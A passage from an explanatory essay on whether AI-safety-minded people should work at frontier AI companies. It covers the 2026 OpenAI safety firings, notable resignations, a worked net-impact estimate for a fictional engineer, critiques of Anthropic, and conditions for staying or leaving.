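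The researchers gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, which they published on 8 October (Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*). They deny leaking a story about Astra to the press and deny stepping outside the mandates of their jobs. Each also described a different reason for the dismissal:

- Korbak said the head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He got nothing in writing, and a security guard took his badge and walked him out, as Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reported.
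- Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep models' reasoning readable. He said OpenAI told him he had talked too much to outside safety organisations and implied that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. According to the letter, he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing documents.
- Wang said the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she clicked on a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

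Constantin writes that, according to later reports, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then a researcher at Redwood Research, which had investigated the break-in together with METR. Someone leaking secrets might choose that setting, but so might anyone who cares about security, as many people in this field do. Because of the setting, the messages that would settle the question may no longer exist.

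Despite the tone of the dispute, both sides agree that the three researchers talked to outside safety experts and that OpenAI wanted outside experts involved. They disagree about what the researchers shared and whether the rules allowed it. Korbak and Balesni were doing unusual work, and Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the investigation while it was under way, so two people could honestly reach different conclusions about the same message. Such a difference in interpretation would not explain Wang's case, which concerns an inbox.

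It seems unlikely that OpenAI fired them for their opinions alone, because hundreds of its employees had signed *Pacing the Frontier* and many still worked there. Contact with outsiders probably mattered more, at least for Korbak and Balesni. That would fit with their having broken the rules, but also with the company wanting outsiders to see less. Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026) says the three fought to keep AI systems' workings visible and to let outsiders look at them. The best evidence would be the written rules from August and September, and how OpenAI treated other employees who did similar things.

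SB 53 might not protect them even if their account is correct. It covers reports to managers, colleagues who can investigate, and the government, but not to METR or Redwood. If the three could show that their warnings inside the company contributed to their dismissals, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired them anyway. If it fired them only for what they told evaluators, the Act offers them little protection, even though talking to an evaluator was part of one man's job.

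On 29 October, twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why this justified dismissal. They also asked Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered publicly.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, argued that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This is nearly right, because although SB 53 requires developers to report critical incidents to the state, the public doesn't see those reports. An evaluator inside the company could fill part of the gap, and on 12 September Altman had promised independent evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's. The dismissed researchers feared that OpenAI would use their case to back out of this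 promise. The company said it remained committed and agreed with the researchers' recommendations, including one to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Until it does, careful employees will probably tell evaluators less than the evaluators need to know.

### What resignations have achieved

The most consequential resignations in the industry led to the founding of Anthropic. Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's vice-president of research, left at the end of 2020 and started the company with several colleagues in 2021. He has since said that it is unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people you trust and pursue your own.

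Anthropic's founders changed practice at other companies. Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within eight months. Governments were asking for such documents around the time of the first AI safety summit, so Anthropic deserves only part of the credit, but it gave its rivals something to copy. Founding Anthropic also added another company at the frontier, with strong reasons to build more powerful models quickly. And OpenAI lost a group of senior people who cared about safety and might have won later arguments there. An ordinary engineer can't follow this example, because few people can raise enough money to train a frontier model.

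Two public resignations followed in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a farewell letter that the world was in peril and that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions. He named no decision he wanted Anthropic to change. Two weeks later the company dropped its unconditional promise to pause, though nothing connects the two events.

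Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, gave much more specific reasons for resigning. She left as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained in the New York Times that people had told the chatbot their most private thoughts and that advertising would create an incentive to exploit them. She also suggested other ways to pay for the service and ways to oversee the use of people's data. OpenAI kept the advertising, but readers learned more about the risk and possible remedies than they do from most resignation letters.

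Jacob Coxon reached a far larger audience when he resigned on 8 September. He was 27 and had spent three years on pre-training, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". According to Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he didn't dismiss their safety work as fake, but he thought it was inadequate under the pressure of competition and that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone. He left the industry two months before his stock options would have vested, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*.

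paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post written five days later, put the views of Coxon's thread at 169 million, 28 times as many as Leike's resignation had received. That makes about six million for Leike, who was much more senior and had run the team he was writing about. Rank therefore doesn't explain the difference. Coxon wrote a few weeks after AI models had broken into real companies, when the public had a reason to listen.

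Coxon's colleagues' response was more unusual than his thread. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Hubinger believed Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that two current employees had publicly agreed with Coxon. According to paddo, even Amodei said he mostly agreed with Coxon, but then set out how Anthropic would continue developing AI.

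The public mainly learned from Coxon that people who build these systems fear them. He revealed no hidden test result. Hubinger's reply made it very hard to dismiss him as a disgruntled former employee. Senator Bernie Sanders said the next day that he would introduce a bill to pause AI development. Altman made his promise to evaluators four days after the resignation, and Coxon may have led him to make it sooner, though Huo presents it as a response to wider safety concerns and says that OpenAI was following Anthropic. Anthropic paused releases of new advanced models almost three months later, but too much else had happened by then to give Coxon much of the credit.

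| Who left | Changed practice? | Informed the public? | Created a rival? | Removed a critic? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's founders, 2020–21 | Yes, by publishing a policy that rivals copied | Little at the time | Yes | Yes, several senior ones |
| Jan Leike, 2024 | No clear change | Yes, about his team's lack of resources | No, but he joined Anthropic | Yes, and OpenAI broke up his team |
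| Daniel Kokotajlo, 2024 | Yes, OpenAI withdrew its exit terms | Yes | No | Yes |
| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | No visible change | Only in general terms | No | Yes |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | No, the advertising continued | Yes, with specific proposals | No | Yes |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Perhaps sped up access for evaluators | Yes, on an enormous scale | No | Yes, though other critics stayed |

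The table includes only resignations that people noticed. Many others must have left quietly for similar reasons, so the typical effect is surely smaller than the table suggests. None of the six was an ordinary applied engineer, although Coxon's resignation attracted attention even though he was neither famous nor a manager.

### Staying or going

The main argument for staying is access. An employee sees test results months before the public, can repeat a doubtful evaluation, and can still object to the next launch. A former employee's knowledge goes out of date quickly when companies release new models every few weeks. The replacement may also care less. Hirschman's account of exit suggests that resignations may leave a safety team with the members who complain least.

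Hubinger's reply to Coxon is also a good argument for staying. He told the public more or less the same thing as Coxon and kept his job leading the work. But speaking out while employed depends on the employer's tolerance, which can change quickly. Korbak lost his job about three weeks after he wrote that he was glad he could criticise OpenAI openly. The reason for his dismissal is disputed, but the timing alone will make others more cautious.

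People who stay often hope that one of their objections will eventually succeed. If each objection had a 5% chance of success and the chances were independent, ten objections would give about a 40% chance that at least one succeeded. But the chances are rarely independent. A manager who has rejected four requests because the launch date can't move will probably reject the fifth for the same reason. An employee in this situation learns more by asking what would change the manager's mind than by making another request.

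The case for resigning is strongest when the employee's own work contributes to the harm. Coxon helped make models more capable, so staying meant doing more of what he objected to. But when a safety researcher resigns, the company loses some of its caution as well as some labour. Resigning also removes a conflict of interest, because it is difficult to judge an employer fairly while waiting for shares to vest, and employees can always find a reason to wait for the next batch.

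Platformer described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter in which the companies hired idealistic people to build safeguards, gave their work priority for a while, then gradually cut their funding as commercial pressure grew. Staff at AI companies can watch for the same decline. Members of a safety team that has lost its computing power, its access to test results and its meetings with executives over the past year have much less reason to stay than they did when they joined.

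For an applied engineer, quitting over a general worry will seldom achieve much, because the company can refill the post and newspapers won't write about it. Resigning is more likely to have an effect if the engineer does it before the decision at issue is made, over something specific and together with colleagues. Even then, the engineer should first raise the concern internally and keep a dated record of the reply. Keeping that record by copying confidential files onto a personal device gives the company a separate and often valid reason for dismissal. A lawyer can explain which notes are safe to keep and which authority can lawfully receive the rest, and it is much better to ask before resigning or talking to a reporter.

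## Deciding whether such a job does more good than harm

Turning down a job is easier than resigning from one after three years, with friends on the team and shares about to vest. People who hope to make AI safer therefore have good reason to estimate a job's effects before they accept it. If they decline, the company will usually hire someone else, so they need to compare themselves with that person.

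### The calculation

For one year in the job, the net effect is

(*S* − *S*₀) + *G* − (*A* − *A*₀)

Here *S* is the good that the applicant does by making AI safer, and *S*₀ is the good that the replacement would have done in the same post. *G* is the value of the skills and information the applicant gains, counted only to the extent that the applicant later uses them for safety. *A* is the harm the applicant does by making risky AI systems arrive sooner, and *A*₀ is the harm the replacement would have done in the same way.

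The replacement counts on both sides, because someone who would have done the harm anyway would probably have done much of the good, too.

The numbers below are invented, because nobody knows the real values. 100 points stand for the good that an experienced safety researcher does in a year at an independent non-profit.

| | Applied product engineer | Pretraining engineer | Evaluation engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
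| Safety influence (*S*) | 8 | 5 | 150 |
| Replacement's safety influence (*S*₀) | 3 | 2 | 110 |
| Skills and information (*G*) | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Acceleration cost (*A*) | 40 | 400 | 30 |
| Replacement's acceleration cost (*A*₀) | 36 | 340 | 25 |
| Net effect | +11 | −37 | +55 |

Dana, the fictional engineer with the homework chatbot, is in the first column. The pretraining engineer makes large training runs more efficient, which greatly speeds up AI development and leaves little room for safety work. The evaluation engineer builds the tests that managers read before a launch.

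Dana's result depends on whether the company could fill her post with someone else. If it couldn't, *S*₀ and *A*₀ would both be zero, and her net effect would be 8 + 10 − 40, or −22. With these numbers, her job does more good than harm on average only if the company has more than a two-in-three chance of finding someone else.

The result for the pretraining engineer depends most on how good the replacement would be. In the table, the replacement speeds up AI 85% as much as the engineer does, which gives a total of −37. At 95%, the total would be +3. Nobody can measure this percentage, but a small change in it is enough to make a harmful job slightly useful. The total also becomes positive if the engineer thinks this particular company makes the world safer by moving faster. The 60 points of extra acceleration then count as a benefit, and the total is +83.

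The evaluation engineer has to ask what managers do with the tests. If managers use them only to justify launches they have already decided on, good tests may do harm by making a bad decision look careful. Both safety figures would then be negative, and the total would be −40 + 20 − 5, or −25. In that case, being better at the job than the replacement would increase the harm.

A positive total isn't enough to justify taking the job. If the evaluation engineer could achieve a net effect of 70 points at an outside evaluator, joining the company would do 15 points less good.

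### What career advisers recommend

After three surveys of experts, 80,000 Hours gives the short answer "it's complicated". It recommends some jobs at frontier companies in technical safety research, governance, information security, and the design of rules for releasing models. It advises people to avoid jobs that make models more powerful, and jobs in product, sales, communications and operations, unless they trust the company enough to be delighted by its success. It gives this advice because it thinks most jobs mainly help the company grow and speed up AI.

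This advice is hard for Dana to apply. Product jobs are on the list of jobs to avoid, but 80,000 Hours also thinks that fine-tuning models and building applications speed up AI less than training larger models does. It adds that good products attract investment, which pays for the larger models. The advice dates from August 2024, and companies now rely much more on reinforcement learning after pre-training, so some post-training engineers now belong closer to the second column of the table than the first.

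Experts disagree more than this compromise suggests. For *Anonymous advice*, 80,000 Hours asked 22 well-informed people whether someone worried about AI should take a job that advances its capabilities, and published the 11 answers it received. One adviser thought that nobody had a plan to stop artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that can do most things people can) from destroying the world, and that people should work only where they wouldn't push the technology forward or excite others into joining the field. Another thought that worried people overestimated the danger of advancing capabilities, because one engineer or researcher usually has a small effect that the job's benefits can easily outweigh.

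Several advisers distinguished between kinds of work. One thought a junior technical job at a leading company was worthwhile for most people early in their careers, because the training would do more good than their work would do harm. The same adviser was much more negative about raising money for a company or creating hype, which speed up AI and teach little that is useful for safety. Another warned against work that makes training large models more efficient, but told students not to worry about their own projects.

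A third adviser, knowing nothing else about a person, would favour their taking a capabilities job to learn skills, provided they kept in touch with people who worry about AI. The adviser would favour taking one to lobby from inside only if the post was very senior. That seems right, since no ordinary applied engineer is known to have stopped a launch.

80,000 Hours picked people it knew to have a range of views, so the answers show how far informed people disagree but not how common each opinion is. 80,000 Hours also discloses that a co-founder of its largest funder is married to Anthropic's president.

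### Whether the replacement would be less careful

80,000 Hours thinks an applicant's choice can matter even when a company gets many applications. A company usually offers a job to the person it expects to do it best, so if that person declines, the runner-up would probably do the harmful work slightly less well. High salaries and fast hiring suggest that the companies are short of good people, in which case each acceptance adds to the work that gets done. A person who believes that a job is harmful also has an ordinary moral reason to refuse it, even if someone else will accept.

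A reader replying to Remmelt Ellen's *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs* argued the opposite. The reader expected that whoever took the job instead would be less skilled and less concerned about safety. Beliefs within an organisation tend to converge, so each worried employee may shift them a little. The reader preferred capabilities jobs in some ways, because colleagues find it harder to dismiss an engineer who worries about catastrophe than a safety specialist who does.

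Neither side offers evidence about actual runners-up. The answer probably differs between companies. Anthropic screens candidates for commitment to its mission, so Dana's replacement there would probably worry about AI too, and *S* − *S*₀ would be small. At a company that cares less about safety, the replacement might never have thought about it, but managers would be less inclined to listen to Dana. *Ten people on the inside* describes an imaginary careless company with ten employees who are seriously concerned about catastrophe, and suggests that even so few might matter.

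Ellen thinks it is a mistake to consider one applicant at a time. If 80,000 Hours and similar organisations all stopped recommending these jobs, a whole community would learn that the work was harmful and might begin to restrict it. A company can easily replace one engineer, but if a thousand turn it down, it has to hire people it ranked much lower and leave some posts empty. An applicant who quietly declines an offer achieves little of this, so the argument suits a public campaign better than a private career choice.

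### How much one engineer speeds up AI

One of the anonymous advisers tried to estimate how much one more person would speed up progress. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more person would increase the total by 1/6,000. If everyone contributed equally, the extra person would bring a year's progress forward by about an hour and a half.

Even this small loss of time may matter. If each extra year of preparation reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, losing an hour and a half would cause an average of about 13,000 deaths in a population of eight billion. The adviser can accept this because the same stakes also multiply the benefits of having a worried person gain skills and influence. The adviser judged, without measuring either, that those benefits were likely to be much larger than the harm.

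Contributions are also very unequal. Another adviser thought that top researchers and engineers single-handedly produced large amounts of the field's progress. An AI technologist told the venture capitalist who wrote the Brookings commentary that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model. If those 100 people did all the work in equal shares, each would bring a year's progress forward by three to four days.

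The commentary argues that the people who build AI have more power over it than chief executives do, because they are so hard to replace. It calls on them to use this power to demand a seat on the board or a formal council that advises executives. But being hard to replace also increases the harm they do by speeding up AI development. If a company would struggle to release a model without a particular researcher, that researcher's ordinary work helps it a great deal. Applied engineers have little power, but they also do little to speed up development.

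The author count is from 2021, and AI now writes most of the code at leading companies. An extra engineer who mainly writes code probably adds less than in 2021, while one who directs many AI agents well may add more.

Time matters most for safety problems that people can't solve faster by hiring more researchers. One adviser imagined a problem that would take 20 years to solve without AGI, or 10 years once AGI exists, and supposed that somebody would cause a catastrophe five years after AGI arrives. Researchers could solve half of the problem in those five years, but they would need ten years before AGI to solve the other half. If AGI arrived in nine years, they would have solved only 95% of the problem by the time of the catastrophe.

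But it could also have advantages if advanced AI arrived sooner. 80,000 Hours points out that computer chips may keep accumulating during a delay, which would make progress more sudden when it resumed and leave people less time to adapt. One anonymous adviser thought that an earlier arrival would mean fewer competing developers at the most dangerous time. These effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them, and people who already want the job have a motive to believe in them. An applicant who relies on these effects should be able to explain why they would occur at this company this year.

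### What insiders learn

Information is part of *G*, and people sometimes take a job at an AI company mainly to find out what is happening there. *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?* (Buck and Anders, 2026) estimates the value of this information for Buck, a well-connected safety researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research. He guessed that it would help him about as much as knowing now what he would know in two and a half months. This was close to the median view of the company staff he had asked.

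The most valuable information insiders gain is about safety work. They know much more than outsiders about how a company trains its models to behave well, which problems come up and how it fixes them. They can also see how their colleagues react to evidence of misbehaviour and which colleagues they can trust. Early knowledge of new models is less useful than it used to be. OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, but by the time Buck and Anders wrote, companies usually released models soon after testing them. Technical secrets were the least valuable, because freely downloadable models were not far behind.

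Insiders also miss a lot, because they see only some of their own company's secrets and none of other companies'. Buck and Anders think a technical employee knows more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider doesn't.

For Dana, the benefit could be larger than two and a half months, because she doesn't have friends at several companies the way a researcher does. It may also have grown since the estimate was made. Buck and Anders expected companies to become more secretive once AI sped up their own research, and in November 2026 Anthropic paused general releases of new advanced models. During such a pause, employees can study models that outsiders can't use. But knowing secrets does little good if the employee can't act on them or tell anyone, and an engineer on a product team may not have access to the unreleased models.

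### Whether safety staff lend a company undeserved credibility

Ellen believes safety research inside these companies does more harm than good. Methods for controlling a model make it easier to sell, and research on dangerous abilities can give colleagues ideas for building new ones. Managers can also move safety staff to other work. A company that looks serious about safety can more easily recruit idealistic researchers, win over politicians and attract customers, which Ellen calls "safety-washing".

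Human feedback helped turn a research tool into ChatGPT, which supports the point about products. Ellen's evidence on reassignment is much weaker. He had heard second hand that Google managers were making DeepMind's safety researchers spend time on a product launch, but said he couldn't confirm it. Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that the organisation disagreed with Ellen and thought some readers should work at these companies, even in non-safety roles. It had removed one job that Ellen flagged, because the job looked more focused on capabilities than it had in the original advert.

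Other critics say that one more safety researcher barely helps, because no company has a workable plan for controlling AI much smarter than people, and all of them put far more effort into making it more powerful. This objection is hard to reconcile with the claim that one more engineer does serious harm. If one person is too few to matter in a company of thousands, that applies to both. The critics can answer that the engineer matters more because capabilities work is succeeding and safety work is failing. The dispute then depends on whether current safety research is making progress on the hard problems, which an applicant should judge from the research of the team they would join.

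AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector* cites Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, who says that Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself while paying too little attention to the harm that chatbots already do. Career advisers can also add to a company's reputation. *80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI from the job board* argues that they shouldn't give free resources to a company that had behaved recklessly, but accepts that a job there might make sense for some individuals.

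A safety team plausibly improves a company's image, and Anthropic recruits people through its mission. Critics haven't shown how much politicians or customers rely on that image, or how much of it is undeserved. It would be useful evidence if an official cited a company's safety team as a reason not to regulate it.

The effect must also depend on the employee. Almost no one will trust a company more because Dana joined it, but a famous safety researcher who joins and never criticises the company may lend it much credibility. Staff can also reduce a company's credibility, as Evan Hubinger may have done by publicly agreeing with Jacob Coxon.

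### How pay and colleagues change people's views

Several of the anonymous advisers worried more about how the job would change the employee than about the employee's effect on the company. One had noticed that people at companies developing AI capabilities tended to think alignment would be fairly easy, and attributed this partly to conformity and wishful thinking. Another imagined someone who joins to learn skills, makes friends with AI researchers, and comes to believe that the risk is overblown without hearing an argument they would have accepted when they joined.

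Buck and Anders know company employees who moderately changed their minds about the risk of misaligned AI because of inside information, although others said that such information made little difference to them. Such a change may mean that the employee has learned something. Comparing their new reasons with the ones they gave before joining would help to tell, but hardly anyone writes down their earlier reasons.

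Departures can also make it look as if employees' views have changed when, on average, they haven't. Suppose 100 worried people join a company, and after two years half are more worried and half are less. If 30 of the more worried ones resign, 50 of the remaining 70 are less worried than when they joined. An outsider who talks to the staff will conclude that the job makes people complacent, and new employees will hear mostly reassuring opinions.

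80,000 Hours says that pay also keeps some employees from leaving as soon as they think they should, although Daniel Kokotajlo and Coxon both resigned at great financial cost.

These pressures reduce *G*. Dana's 10 points could come from skills worth 20 points and a 50% chance that she later uses them for safety. If a comfortable salary and relaxed colleagues lower that chance to 10%, *G* falls to 2 and her net effect drops from +11 to +3. Slightly more harm from acceleration would then make her net effect negative.

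### Anthropic as the hardest case

Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic because they wanted to develop AI more safely, so it should have the strongest claim of any frontier company to the help of engineers who worry about AI. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had studied AI risk at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, set out the case for working at Anthropic when he took a job there in November 2025 to help design Claude's character.

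In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith puts the chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future at 10% or more, and says that Anthropic could play an important part in that. He thinks no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that a wiser world wouldn't allow Anthropic or its rivals to build superintelligence yet.

He joined because frontier companies can do some useful things better than anyone else, and he thinks Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. It can study the most advanced models, share evidence of danger, set an example for the industry and support good regulation. He feels worse about a world without Anthropic, but admits that the comparison is difficult because Anthropic's staff would be doing something else in that world, perhaps something better. He is also wary of any plan that relies on the company taking steps that would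 cripple its business.

Carlsmith adds that an individual can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall, so his decision doesn't depend entirely on his opinion of Anthropic. One reader replied that his post read like a full justification for not taking the job, and wanted him to work for an international treaty instead. Both positions are reasonable, but Carlsmith's is a less useful guide for Dana because Anthropic hired Carlsmith for work that few other people could do.

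*The MisAnthropic Statement* is much harsher, concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, organised it in November 2026, just before Anthropic's shares began trading. The signers say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that improves itself, although the company warns that people could lose control of such AI or that it could put too much power in a few hands. They also accuse Anthropic of using its safety branding to attract investors, employees and the public while weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for regulation that served its own interests.

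In *AISN #86*, the organisers' newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) counted more than 1,000 signers within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and several winners of the Nobel Prize and the Fields Medal. In *'Not a safe AI company'*, Constantin (2026) reported that accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible, signed alongside safety researchers. These groups have very different objections to Anthropic, so the number of signers doesn't show how many people think that safety work there does harm.

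In February 2026, Anthropic did drop its unconditional promise to pause, as the signers charge. They say it weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair to that change because the company published the new policy with its reasons. The word fits some older complaints better. Carlsmith mentions one about a security requirement that Anthropic had narrowed so that it no longer covered employees with access to the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. The charge about lobbying is harder to judge, since Anthropic also opposed the Illinois bill that would have shielded developers from some liability.

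Ten days after the statement, an Anthropic spokesperson replied to the company's critics in general terms. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports the spokesperson as saying that Anthropic wanted to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, and that it remained true to this vision. The month before, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had defended the same strategy with more specific evidence. *“I take responsibility”* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and turned away companies under Chinese control. Both decisions probably cost Anthropic money, which makes them better evidence than a slogan. But they don't refute the charge that Anthropic is racing, because it could hold back a release and still develop more powerful models at full speed.

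Whether a job at Anthropic does more good than harm depends mainly on whether the company's presence makes its rivals more careful or faster. Amodei hopes that they will copy its precautions, and they did copy its first safety policy. After Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described the opposite effect, in which looser commitments speed up development and the faster race gives companies a reason to loosen their commitments further. Both effects probably exist, and nobody has a good way to compare their size.

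Nate Soares, one of the signers, proposed a more practical standard in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is moral to build a dangerous technology because you think you can do it more safely than your competitors, but he is confident that anyone who does has an even greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances. An applicant can check whether Anthropic meets this standard by looking for times it supported a rule that would bind every developer and cost Anthropic a lot.

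Applicants also need to judge the company as it is now. Nolan reported that Anthropic had grown to more than 5,000 employees and that, according to former staff and others who know the company, it had sometimes struggled to keep its safety-conscious culture. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that many researchers he knew considered Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". That could be true simply because Anthropic has some of the most powerful models, even if it is more careful than its rivals.

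The dispute matters most to the pretraining engineer, whose impact depends on whether speeding up Anthropic is good or bad. The evaluation engineer may do good even if the signers are right about the company, as long as someone acts on the test results.

### Choosing a job and deciding when to leave

Companies still differ widely on safety. In Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, and moved Meta up from sixth place to fourth. Mistral told Axios that the approach penalised developers who let customers download their models and add their own safeguards (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). Such rankings are a good starting point, but an applicant should also look for times when the company gave up money or delayed a launch for safety.

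The team often matters more than the company. Applicants can ask to speak to someone who recently left the team, and find out whether the team's tests have changed a product. They should also make sure the job stays the same during hiring, because 80,000 Hours has heard of companies that encouraged applicants for safety jobs to try out for other roles. Learning from a good evaluation team is a realistic plan for a junior engineer, but one who hopes to change the company's strategy will probably be disappointed.

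Some terms are worth settling in writing before signing:

- **Publishing.** Carlsmith agreed that Anthropic would approve what he wrote about his work there, but that he could write freely about AI in general if he made clear that he spoke only for himself.
- **Outside contacts.** The contract or a written policy should explain what staff may tell evaluators, and whether any non-disparagement terms continue after they leave.
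- **Shares.** Applicants should know when their shares vest and when they can sell them. One reader of *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* asked why Carlsmith would accept shares at all, since someone who judges whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by saying no. Carlsmith's own precaution is to live so that he can afford to leave or see the shares lose their value.
- **Reassignment.** A safety researcher can ask whether managers may move them to capabilities work, and what happens if they refuse.

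Jobs at other employers may offer more influence than you would expect from their salaries. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute can't match AI companies' pay, so they have more trouble hiring. Their second-choice candidate may be much weaker than their first, which would increase *S* − *S*₀. METR and Apollo Research develop tests for dangerous behaviour, and universities and think tanks employ people to work on safety and policy. Engineers can also learn machine learning at a company that doesn't advance the frontier, such as one that builds medical tools.

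A commenter on *80,000 Hours is producing AI in Context* argues that years of advice to join AI companies drew the most ethically motivated people away from academia, which weakened it as an independent critic and adviser to governments. The commenter gives no figures, but it makes sense that each independent expert would be more valuable when there are fewer of them. Outsiders have less access to the models, but if Buck's estimate is right, a well-connected researcher loses only a modest amount of information by working outside the companies.

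Anyone who still prefers the company should decide before starting what would make them leave, because the salary and friendships could later sway their judgment. For Carlsmith, being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would be a strong reason to leave, though he thought he was more likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

Dana might write down four conditions for staying:

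1. By the end of the first year, she can name a safety improvement that her team wouldn't have made without her.
2. Nobody has moved her to work on making frontier models more powerful.
3. Her product has a written limit on dangerous answers, and the company has not launched a version that exceeds it.
4. She has enough savings to live for a year without a salary.

If the first condition fails, she asks for a different team and gives it six months. If the second or third fails, she starts looking for another job. The fourth is meant to make the others believable. She gives a dated copy of the conditions to a friend who doesn't work in AI, and they review it together every six months, ideally well before her next shares vest. She can change a condition if she learns something new, but she has to explain the change to someone who has no shares in the company.
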